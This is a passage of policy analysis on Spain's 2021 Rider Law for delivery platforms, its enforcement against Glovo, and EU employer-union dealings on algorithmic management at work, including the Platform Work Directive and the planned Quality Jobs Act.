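The labour ministry had begun preparing a law before the ruling, with a public consultation in June 2020. On 28 October it opened formal talks with the union confederations CCOO and UGT, the employers' confederation CEOE, and CEPYME, which represents small and medium-sized firms. The talks ended in a deal on 10 March 2021.

| | Wanted | Got |
|---|---|---|
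| CCOO and UGT | Employee status for all platform workers, and a register of platforms | Employee status for delivery workers only, no register, and a right to algorithm information in all firms |
| CEOE | A law limited to delivery, with each rider free to choose self-employment | A law limited to delivery, without the choice |
| Delivery platforms | A special category of self-employment for riders | Three more months before the law took effect |

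The platforms were represented in CEOE because Glovo had joined in 2019 and the digital business association Adigital sat on CEOE's board. But CEOE also represented logistics companies, and according to Eurofound's *Riders’ law*, the parcel firms Seur, Nacex, DHL and Correos Express wanted Glovo to follow the same rules as everyone else. The online magazine Social Europe reports that CEOE signed the agreement after internal disputes, and that it was Spain's eighth agreement between government, unions and employers in 15 months.

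CEOE's decision to sign is easier to understand given that the firms that stood to lose most were a small minority of its membership. Most of its members already employed their staff, so the presumption of employment cost them nothing, and limiting it to delivery protected members that used self-employed people in other industries. After the Supreme Court ruling, refusing to sign would probably not have saved the platforms' model for long. CEOE also had many other matters to settle with the same ministers.

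APS, the association of Deliveroo, Stuart, Glovo and Uber Eats, had no seat of its own in the negotiations. It objected that making algorithms more transparent could endanger the industry, and that the government had legislated by decree without consulting restaurants and riders. Uber and Deliveroo argued that the law ignored riders who wanted to stay self-employed.

More than 2,000 riders demonstrated against the law in March 2021, and several riders' associations asked the European Commission to stop it. The rival group Riders x Derechos ("riders for rights"), which campaigned for employee status, replied that platforms supported those associations. Neither side took part in the negotiations, although the unions that did, UGT and CCOO, shared most of Riders x Derechos' demands.

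### How the deal became law

CCOO's *Acuerdo de la Mesa de Diálogo Social*, the text of the agreement, is drafted as a decree-law, and its rule on riders begins with the same words as the final statute. The government adopted the decree in May 2021, with effect from 12 August. Unions disliked the three-month gap, and Brave New Europe's *Union anger as Riders Law finally decreed in Spain* reported their fear that platforms would use it to disconnect riders.

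Parliament approved the decree in June and passed an ordinary law in September. The conservative Partido Popular, the liberal Ciudadanos and the far-right Vox voted against it, even though the employers had signed the agreement. Vox also challenged the decree before the Constitutional Court, arguing that the government had justified the urgency of the rule on riders but not of the rule on algorithms (BOE, 2023). The law remains in force.

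### A presumption and a right to information

BOE's *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (2021) has only two substantive rules. One presumes that a person paid to deliver goods is an employee if the company organises, directs or controls the work through an algorithm on a digital platform. The control can be indirect or implicit, so a company cannot escape the rule just by letting riders choose when to log in. The company can still argue that a rider is independent, but it now has the burden of proof.

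The other rule requires companies in every industry to tell their employees' legal representatives the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions, hiring or job retention. According to the preamble, this requirement does not override trade secrets.

Both rules matter for safety, because a Spanish employer has to protect its employees' health and an algorithm that rewards speed can work against that duty. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, links the two rules to two underlying causes of the dangers platform workers face.

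### What a company must disclose

A committee of experts appointed by the labour ministry explained the duty in a guide, *Información algorítmica en el ámbito laboral* (Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues, 2022), which uses a simplified delivery platform as its example. The platform's algorithm excludes riders more than 1 km from the restaurant. It then scores the rest, giving equal weight to how close they are and how many busy hours they worked in the past two weeks. The rider with the highest score gets the first offer, and the next rider gets it if the first declines.

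As an invented example, suppose distance and busy hours worked are each scored from 0 to 10. Ana is 300 metres away, so she scores 7 for distance, but she has worked few busy hours, so she scores 2 for hours. Bilal is 800 metres away and scores 2 for distance, but he has worked most busy evenings and scores 9 for hours.

Ana: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5

Bilal: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5

Bilal gets the offer although he is much farther away. A representative who knows the weights can see that riders who skip busy evenings lose orders, even if the company calls those shifts voluntary. The representative could then ask the company to lower the weight or not to count sick days.

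According to the guide, the company must also disclose which decisions it automates, what software it uses and who supplied it, whether the model is a "black box" whose reasoning is hard to trace, and whether a qualified person can overrule it. The company must disclose any change to the weights that alters the results. Under this reading, a company that buys its software from a vendor still has to explain it.

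This right to information is weaker than a German works council's right to refuse monitoring software. Baylos places it on the lowest level of employee participation, because the company must inform employee representatives but need not consult them. CCOO (2021) told its members that the right would give representatives control over technology. Verfassungsblog (2021), a legal blog, replied that information is only a first step towards control and that the law provides no mechanism for going further. It also argued that the law left out workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, since they have no works council. However, Ius Laboris' *Algorithms, artificial intelligence and employees’ right to information in Spain and beyond* points out that the personnel delegates elected in smaller firms hold the same right.

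### How representatives use the right

There is little evidence on how often representatives use the right. The official figures on collective agreements about new technology do not show whether the negotiators had used it.

The first question in *Requerimiento legal para la petición de información* (2025), a template letter for works councils and union branches, is whether the company uses any algorithm or AI to make decisions about work. Its drafters evidently expected that some representatives would still not know this four years after the law took effect. CCOO argues that European legal doctrine requires companies to provide the information without being asked.

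The data given to individual riders is better documented. For *GDPoweR* (Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues, 2025), riders at Glovo and Just Eat requested their personal data from the companies under EU data protection law, which gives each individual that right. Both companies provided some data, but its scope was limited. Many workers did not know they could ask, feared reprisals if they did, and had little idea how algorithms affected their conditions. The sample was small and is not presented as representative. The study also does not directly show what companies give to works councils, which have a broader legal right to information about the system's logic.

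Even limited data can be useful if there is an agreement to compare them with. Researchers used one Just Eat rider's records from November 2022 to July 2024 to check whether the company complied with the working hours in its collective agreement.

### The platforms' responses

The labour ministry estimated that the law would affect about 17,000 riders without employment contracts. The companies they worked for reacted very differently from one another.

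Just Eat welcomed the law. It had already stopped using self-employed riders, though largely by subcontracting. Social Europe's *Platforms put a spoke in the wheels of Spain’s riders’ law* reported that Just Eat promised to hire more riders directly. The company also negotiated a collective agreement with UGT and CCOO. Stuart, a courier company, promised to employ a large part of its fleet.

Deliveroo announced on 30 July 2021 that it planned to leave Spain. It said the law was not the deciding factor but had brought the decision forward.

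Glovo left CEOE in protest at the deal and kept using self-employed riders under revised terms. By October 2020, inspectors had identified 17,950 falsely self-employed riders, more than 11,000 of them at Glovo. The labour ministry announced penalties of about €79 million against the company in September 2022 and about €57 million in January 2023, but Glovo did not change its model.

In 2022 Spain also made false self-employment a criminal offence. Prosecutors brought a complaint against Glovo's chief executive, Óscar Pierre, and a Barcelona judge summoned him to testify in December 2024. The day before the hearing, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders, and it did so in 2025. Unions linked the announcement to the case, while Pierre called the timing a "coincidence", according to the news site EUobserver. One rider told the site that he now had 30 days of holiday a year, a fixed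 monthly salary and union representation.

In July 2026 the defence in the criminal case asked the judge to dismiss it and accused the labour inspectorate of bias (Público, *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa*, 2026). On 22 September the judge instead closed the investigation and gave the parties ten days to file their submissions before a trial. Prosecutors and the union CGT had asked for this (Solé Altimira, *El juez sienta en el banquillo al fundador de Glovo*, 2026). The Spanish CGT, which is separate from the French confederation of the same name, had not signed the 2021 agreement.

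According to the judge's order, described in Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026), Glovo resisted after the courts had ruled against it. When provincial inspectorates asked it to prove that it had recognised the riders concerned as employees, it answered only that the original relationship no longer existed. The judge found, at the investigation stage and before any trial, that the riders had kept working under the same conditions, in a system that set their prices and controlled them through an algorithm.

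Other disputes are still open. In August 2026 the high court in Murcia ruled that Glovo's 140 riders there should be registered as employees, according to *CCOO celebra la decisión judicial del TSJMU* (2026). A few weeks later the Catalan labour inspectorate opened a sanctions case against Glovo and its subcontractors for keeping the service running in a heatwave, according to Europa Press's *La Inspección de Trabajo de Cataluña abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo* (2026). That case concerns riders' physical safety more directly than the contract disputes do.

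### Binding a company that walks away

The agreement alone could not bind Glovo, because CEOE had no power over a member that resigned. Deliveroo, Uber and Glovo all opposed the deal, even though an association they had access to had signed it. The statute extended the duty to all three companies.

But a statute changes behaviour only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employing riders costs a platform 30 a year more than using self-employed ones, so holding out for four years saves 120. If the platform expects a 60 per cent chance of paying 150 in fines and arrears, the expected cost is 90, and it gains by waiting. To remove that gain, the state can raise the fine, catch offenders more reliably or act faster. It can also prosecute the platform's executives, who cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

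The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the criminal case had more effect than the fines. Fines, arrears and lost court cases had been adding up for years, and any of them could have persuaded the company to change its model. Pierre said that Glovo wanted "social peace" and maintained that its earlier model was legal.

The associations' agreement still gave the law something inspectors could not, the support of the main employers' confederation. That support made it harder for Glovo to present the dispute as business against the state. The agreement also gave Just Eat, which complied, a union to negotiate working hours with.

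### Did established firms gain?

The parcel companies stood to gain from the law, which formally ended their rivals' savings on social contributions while leaving their own costs unchanged. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the law was good for riders.

Restaurants that employ their own delivery staff benefit when platforms have to do the same, while those that rely on Glovo may face higher charges. The platforms' association complained that nobody had consulted restaurants.

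Glovo, which broke the rules, may have gained most in the first years. Just Eat paid to employ its riders while Glovo did not, and Deliveroo's exit removed a competitor for both. Slow enforcement put the companies that obeyed at a disadvantage, which worked against the fair competition that the parcel companies had asked for.

The presumption extended to platforms the duties that other employers already had, and the Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion about Glovo without any employers' association taking part. It would therefore be a stretch to call the presumption itself protectionist.

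### How credible the Rider Law is, and whom it favours

Both rules are specific about what a company must do. The presumption names the activity and the form of control it covers, and the ministry's guide lists the facts about an algorithm that representatives should receive. But neither rule sets requirements for how an algorithm behaves. A platform could disclose that it penalises slow riders and keep doing so, unless another law or a collective agreement stopped it.

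The presumption covers delivery platforms whether or not they belong to an association, but it leaves out platforms for cleaning, care or passenger transport. The unions had originally demanded that it cover all digital platforms. In August 2026 the labour ministry opened a consultation on extending it that far because Spain had to implement the EU's Platform Work Directive by 2 December, according to RTVE's *Trabajo lanza una consulta pública* (2026). The algorithm right already covers every industry, though only workplaces with elected or union representatives can use it.

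Inspectors and courts check employment status independently of the platforms. Algorithms get less scrutiny because workers' representatives depend on what the company tells them, and the Rider Law, unlike German law, does not give them a paid expert. Withholding information about algorithms from them is a serious offence under Spanish labour law, but the large penalties so far have concerned employment status.

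Repealing the rules would take a public vote in parliament, while a company could much more easily change its algorithm unnoticed. The guide's advice that companies disclose new weights is therefore important, but it is the committee's interpretation, and the statute does not explicitly require it.

On the entrenchment test, the negotiations were harder for newcomers to enter than the resulting market. The state negotiated only with the organisations it recognised as most representative, which left out riders' own groups, restaurants and customers. A new platform can enter the market if it employs its riders, and the cost of doing so rises with the number of riders, so small firms don't face a fixed cost. But to influence the next agreement, it would have to persuade CEOE or CEPYME, where delivery platforms are a small minority.

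## European employers and unions on AI at work

The EU treaty obliges the Commission to consult European employers and unions before it proposes employment laws, and it lets them write the text themselves. On AI, however, they have produced only one agreement, which is voluntary and was signed in 2020. The EU's only binding rules written specifically for algorithmic management came from the ordinary legislative process and apply only to digital platforms. Spain's government used a comparable route to turn the 2021 agreement on delivery riders into law. This took only about two months because the ministers who negotiated the agreement also drafted the decree.

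### Two consultations and an option to negotiate

Under Articles 154 and 155 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission first asks the European social partners whether the EU should act on a subject, and in what direction. If it still wants to act, it consults them again on the content. At either stage they can tell the Commission that they would rather negotiate. They then have nine months, or longer if they and the Commission agree to extend.

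An agreement can take effect in two ways. If it covers matters within the EU's social policy powers, the signatories can jointly ask for it to become EU law. The Commission then puts it to the Council, which can accept or reject the text but not rewrite it, and the European Parliament has no vote. Otherwise, the signatories' national members carry it out themselves through collective agreements, guidance or requests to their own governments. A worker usually cannot rely on this second type, called an autonomous agreement, in court unless a national law or collective agreement repeats its terms.

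Employers had long resisted bargaining at European level. They accepted it in October 1991, when governments negotiating the Maastricht Treaty seemed likely to allow majority votes on social law, which would have meant that British vetoes no longer protected business. Agreements on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts became directives in the 1990s. Since then, most agreements covering the whole economy have been autonomous, meaning that employers and unions implement them themselves rather than through directives.

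The EU procedure gives its participants less to exchange than the Danish or Spanish one, although it looks more corporatist because a treaty guarantees employers and unions a place in it. The treaty excludes pay and strikes from this area of EU law, so unions cannot offer wage restraint, and the Commission cannot offer tax cuts. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, has fewer favours to seek from the Commission than Spain's employers had from their ministers. It also cannot commit firms directly, because its members are national confederations.

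The threat of legislation is weaker too, because the Commission can propose a law but not pass one. If employers see an 80 per cent chance of a proposal and a 50 per cent chance that Parliament and the governments then adopt it, they will put the chance of a law at only 40 per cent. Governments may also weaken the text, which gives employers less to fear.

### The 2020 agreement on digitalisation

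In June 2020 the ETUC signed the Framework Agreement on Digitalisation with BusinessEurope and the European associations of small firms and public service employers. It covers digital skills, connecting and disconnecting from work, AI, and surveillance. Its section on AI starts from the principle that humans should stay in control of machines at work. Employers that introduce AI should assess risks such as mental strain, guard against unfair bias, and make sure the system is transparent and explainable. Staff should receive information about any software that influences hiring, appraisal, promotion or dismissal, and a worker affected by such a decision can ask for human intervention or contest the result.

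These terms were ambitious for 2020, but the signatories worded most of them as things employers "should" do. They also did not define how much control is enough, so a manager who spends a few seconds approving each of 200 automated shift plans a day is formally in control of all of them.

The signatories chose the autonomous route. Their national members had three years, until June 2023, to carry out the agreement, and reported each year on what they had done. The organisations responsible for implementation were therefore also the main check on it. An earlier autonomous agreement, on telework in 2002, led to guidance in Britain, a national collective agreement in Belgium and legislation in Poland, so how much the same European text helped a worker depended heavily on the country.

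In telecoms, the European trade union and employers' federation later signed a joint statement with a skills plan and a commitment to keep "humans-in-command", according to *Social partners in telecoms sign joint statement on AI*. More detailed results are harder to find. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation's survey of unions showed that agreements on AI are still rare. Some unions that have one would probably have negotiated it anyway.

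In early 2020, employers had little reason to fear a law on AI at work. The Commission was consulting on AI regulation, but it was focused mainly on risky products and uses and had not proposed anything on algorithmic management. The agreement placed little burden on employers, as the earlier inequality predicts when the threat of legislation is weak.

Signing may have further weakened the threat of legislation. In January 2021 Parliament asked for a directive on the right to disconnect, a subject that the agreement also covered. But it added that proposing one before the three years were over would disregard the role of the social partners. Employers thus gained a reason to delay legislation by signing an agreement that required little of them.

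### The telework talks

The social partners next sought binding rules. In their 2022 work programme, they agreed to negotiate new terms on telework and the right to disconnect, and to ask for the result to become a directive. The talks began that October and ended in November 2023 without an agreement. The ETUC blamed the employers and called on the Commission to legislate.

Employers can have less to gain from an agreement if it will become law. If a law imposed by the EU would cost a firm 10, a voluntary agreement costing 1 is worth accepting when the chance of that law is above 10 per cent. An agreement that will become a directive might cost 8, so it is worth accepting only if the chance is above 80 per cent.

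The chance was probably well below that in late 2023. The Commission was nearing the end of its term, with European elections due in June 2024. It opened a first consultation on the subject only in April 2024 and a second in July 2025. BusinessEurope (2025) replied that working conditions in Europe were generally good and that existing law already protected workers extensively. According to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the findings then fed into a wider initiative. Three years after the talks failed, the Commission had still not published a proposal, so employers had not yet lost anything by refusing.

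This outcome fits the threat-of-legislation argument, but it does not show why the talks failed. Employers also objected on substance, with BusinessEurope holding that workers already have no duty to be available outside working hours and that each company can best settle the details.

### The Platform Work Directive

Employers had good reason to expect a law on platform work, because the Commission's programme for 2021 already listed a legislative proposal for the end of that year. *Second phase consultation launched on digital platform workers’ rights* (2021) records that the Commission consulted the social partners from February to April and opened the second stage on 15 June. The social partners could have negotiated at either stage but did not.

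The earlier inequality covers only employers, but unions make a similar calculation. If a directive would be worth 10 to workers and unions put its chance at 0.7, they will want an agreement worth more than 7. If employers put the chance at 0.4, they will concede no more than 4, so the two sides cannot reach a deal. A deal is easiest when unions doubt that a law is coming and employers fear one, as in the Danish pension talks. When both think a law is likely, unions have reason to wait for it, unless negotiators can find terms that protect workers as well as a law would and cost firms less.

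Few of BusinessEurope's members were platforms, so most also had little to lose, and the organisation had less reason to make concessions on the platforms' behalf.

The law the Commission proposed in December 2021 would have presumed that a person was an employee if a platform met two of five criteria. National governments twice failed to back a compromise with Parliament, and the final version, adopted in 2024, leaves each country to set its own conditions for the presumption. Platforms therefore gained something by fighting the law instead of seeking an agreement.

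The chapter on algorithmic management met less resistance. European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls these the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. They go much further than the 2020 agreement:

| Subject | 2020 agreement | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or suspension | Workers can ask for human intervention | A human must take the decision |
| Monitoring | Data collection should have a clear purpose | Bans on using data about emotions, private conversations or time off duty |
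| Safety | Employers should assess risks | Platforms must assess risks and may not use systems that put undue pressure on workers |
| Expert help for representatives | None guaranteed | The platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in the country |
| Penalties | None | National penalties, and data protection fines for some breaches |

Several of these protections also cover people who are genuinely self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid them by winning the argument over employment status.

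Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. That day, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The appeal suggests that some countries were late.

### The Quality Jobs Act

Warehouses and call centres can use software to direct their staff as closely as delivery platforms do, but the EU's Platform Work Directive does not cover them. In September 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a Quality Jobs Act, which could fill that gap.

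The European Commission opened the first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act on 4 December 2025. Its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) reports that 34 European organisations took part, 22 representing employers and 12 representing unions. The second stage ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Algorithmic management was one of five subjects, along with health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

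The Commission had not published its proposal for the Quality Jobs Act by 7 December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano note that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, had hoped to adopt it early that month. On the 7th, *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk, reported that publication was due on 15 December and that unions were already asking the Commission to rework the text. BusinessEurope and the ETUC have so far set out their positions in reply to the consultations, without a published proposal to answer.

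Employers could reasonably expect some initiative, though perhaps not a binding one on AI. In December 2025 the Commission was considering either a law or a package that would be only partly legislative, according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that Parliament called the same month for a directive on algorithmic management in the workplace, with rules on transparency, human oversight and consultation.

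Employers responded to this pressure. In its first reply, BusinessEurope (2026) rejected new legal requirements on AI at work but offered to explore a social dialogue about it. The offer is consistent with the threat-of-legislation argument, since talks could replace a directive or at least postpone it. But the ETUC had already seen voluntary terms on AI produce little and talks on a binding telework agreement collapse. The planned publication date is also only eleven weeks after the second consultation closed, whereas a negotiation could have taken nine months.

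The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from proposal to the deadline for putting it into national law. At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

Companies are adopting the technology much faster. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer, an official EU poll, 42 per cent of smaller companies already used AI or algorithmic management, and nearly half of employers distrusted AI for staffing decisions. Thirty-six per cent reported monitoring performance, but that may be a share of the users alone, which would be about 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed. The survey left out the largest employers, which may well use more of this software.

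### The employers' case that existing law suffices

BusinessEurope lists ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, including the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the directives on health and safety, working time and discrimination. It argues that the EU should enforce and explain these laws instead of adding another, and suggests a tool to gather all existing requirements in one place. It wants more support for skills and lower compliance costs for small firms.

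BusinessEurope argues in part that new duties would slow the adoption of AI when European productivity already trails that of the United States. It adds that AI can make work safer and reduce the cost of adapting jobs for people with disabilities. In a survey it cites, 62 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively.

The employers make a stronger point about overlap. A company that buys software to rate its staff may have to assess it under data protection law, health and safety law and, later, the AI Act. In its *Position paper on AI and algorithmic management at work* (2026), the German employers' confederation (BDA) therefore asks for cross-references between these laws so that companies do not have to repeat the same work. The request is sensible, but a new directive could meet it by letting one assessment count under all of them.

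The list of ten laws is weaker than it looks. It includes the Platform Work Directive, which does not apply to most employers and which BusinessEurope considers too prescriptive to serve as a model. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems since BusinessEurope wrote its reply. BusinessEurope cites the Working Time Directive as a protection, while asking the EU to reverse a court ruling that requires employers to record daily working hours. Without those records, an inspector would find it harder to tell whether an algorithm's schedule gives workers enough rest.

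BusinessEurope also argues that algorithmic management is so common in companies that new rules would disrupt established processes. The concern about disruption is fair, but how common the practice is supports the unions' claim that it has spread ahead of the rules.

### The unions' case for a directive

The unions base their argument on gaps between the existing laws. Pape points out that under the AI Act, employers only have to inform workers about high-risk systems and ensure human oversight, and that the GDPR is unclear about which forms of staff monitoring it allows.

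A warehouse might use a fixed formula to set each worker's hourly target, and raise the target whenever the fastest fifth of the staff beat it. Such simple software may fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. Even if the employer handles the data lawfully and tells everyone how the formula works, the target can climb to a level that injures people. General health and safety law applies, but it sets no specific rule for the formula. Aloisi and De Stefano also argue that a system can satisfy privacy law and still put excessive pressure on workers. They cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The association does not prove that the software caused the strain, since employers may monitor most closely where work is already hard.

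Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess the risks of workplace AI before and during use, suspend harmful systems, and bargain with workers over the introduction and design of AI systems. An OECD experiment in three German firms suggests that such consultation need not reduce productivity.

ETUC (2026) considers binding legislation essential. In a July statement published by the union federation industriAll Europe, it welcomed the subjects of the second consultation but criticised the Commission for often listing non-binding options. It asked for rules on algorithmic management based on "the human in control principle", which employers had accepted voluntarily in 2020. The unions' request for a law suggests that they do not think the voluntary version worked.

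### Different priorities at national level

National organisations defend rule-making at the level where they already have influence. BDA's *Position paper on the European Commission's proposed Quality Jobs Act* (2026) argues that EU and national rules already cover AI at work and that Europe should promote its use. The Bavarian business association vbw (Vereinigung der Bayerischen Wirtschaft) publishes a model works agreement on AI but opposes the European law in *Ablehnung eines Quality Jobs Act der EU* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register. These positions are compatible, because an employer can negotiate with a works council that knows the business and still not want the EU to set the minimum terms.

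Unions also differ in what they want. The Finnish confederations SAK and STTK share a Brussels office whose director, Susanna Salovaara, fears that the political climate will weaken European rules on AI at work, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026). The ETUC represents both confederations as well as the Danish and Swedish unions that would rather bargain than rely on such rules.

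Unions' demands on AI also compete with their other demands. On 1 December 2026, 800 workers from construction, transport, food and hospitality rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The federation of building workers' unions, EFBWW, announced that it and two allied federations would judge the Act solely on whether it includes binding rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. A Commission that wanted union support at the lowest cost to employers could offer binding rules on subcontracting and only guidance on algorithms.

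Employers have tried to shift attention from new EU laws to simplifying existing ones. At a summit of EU leaders and social partners in October 2025, BusinessEurope's representative said the group had already made 68 proposals to simplify EU law, 30 of them on digitalisation, and would soon add 50 more, according to Agence Europe. Such a campaign can make a directive on AI at work less likely without anyone having to oppose the directive itself.

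### How credible the European rules are, and whom they favour

The 2020 agreement covers the right subjects but sets no limit or test that an inspector could apply. The Platform Work Directive is much more specific. For example, an inspector can check whether a person or a program dismissed a courier, although courts will have to decide how much pressure counts as "undue".

The directive's main weakness as a protection against algorithmic management in general is that it leaves out conventional employers. It binds every platform that organises work in the EU, whether or not the company belongs to an employers' association. It also places its duties on the platform that uses the software, so an outside developer is only indirectly accountable.

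Labour inspectors, data protection authorities and courts can check platforms and impose penalties, whereas the main reports on the 2020 agreement came from the signatories' own members. Enforcement of the directive depends on national authorities, which had only just been given the task in December 2026.

Weakening a directive takes a public vote in Parliament and the Council. But the EU now amends many laws at once in simplification packages, where a change to one article can attract little attention. BusinessEurope has already put the Platform Work Directive on its list of laws to simplify. An autonomous agreement is easier to abandon because employers can stop following it without repealing anything.

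The procedure does worse than the directive on the entrenchment test. The Commission consults dozens of organisations, but only a handful negotiate, and they largely choose whom to admit. In the 1990s, larger employers and unions negotiated the parental leave agreement without the European association of small firms, which sued and lost in 1998. The court required the signatories to be representative enough as a group, but did not give every representative organisation a right to join. The association later gained a place in the talks beside the larger employers and signed the 2020 agreement. Job applicants, customers and most self-employed people still have no organisation of their own in the talks.

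Under the directive, even a platform with only 50 couriers must pay for people to review decisions and a process for assessing risks. These costs are largely fixed, so they weigh more on a small entrant. A platform pays for the representatives' expert only if it has more than 250 workers.

Delay has favoured companies that already manage staff by algorithm more than any clause in these texts. They can continue while the EU consults, negotiates and legislates, and by the time a directive arrives they can argue, as BusinessEurope already does, that their systems are too embedded to disturb.
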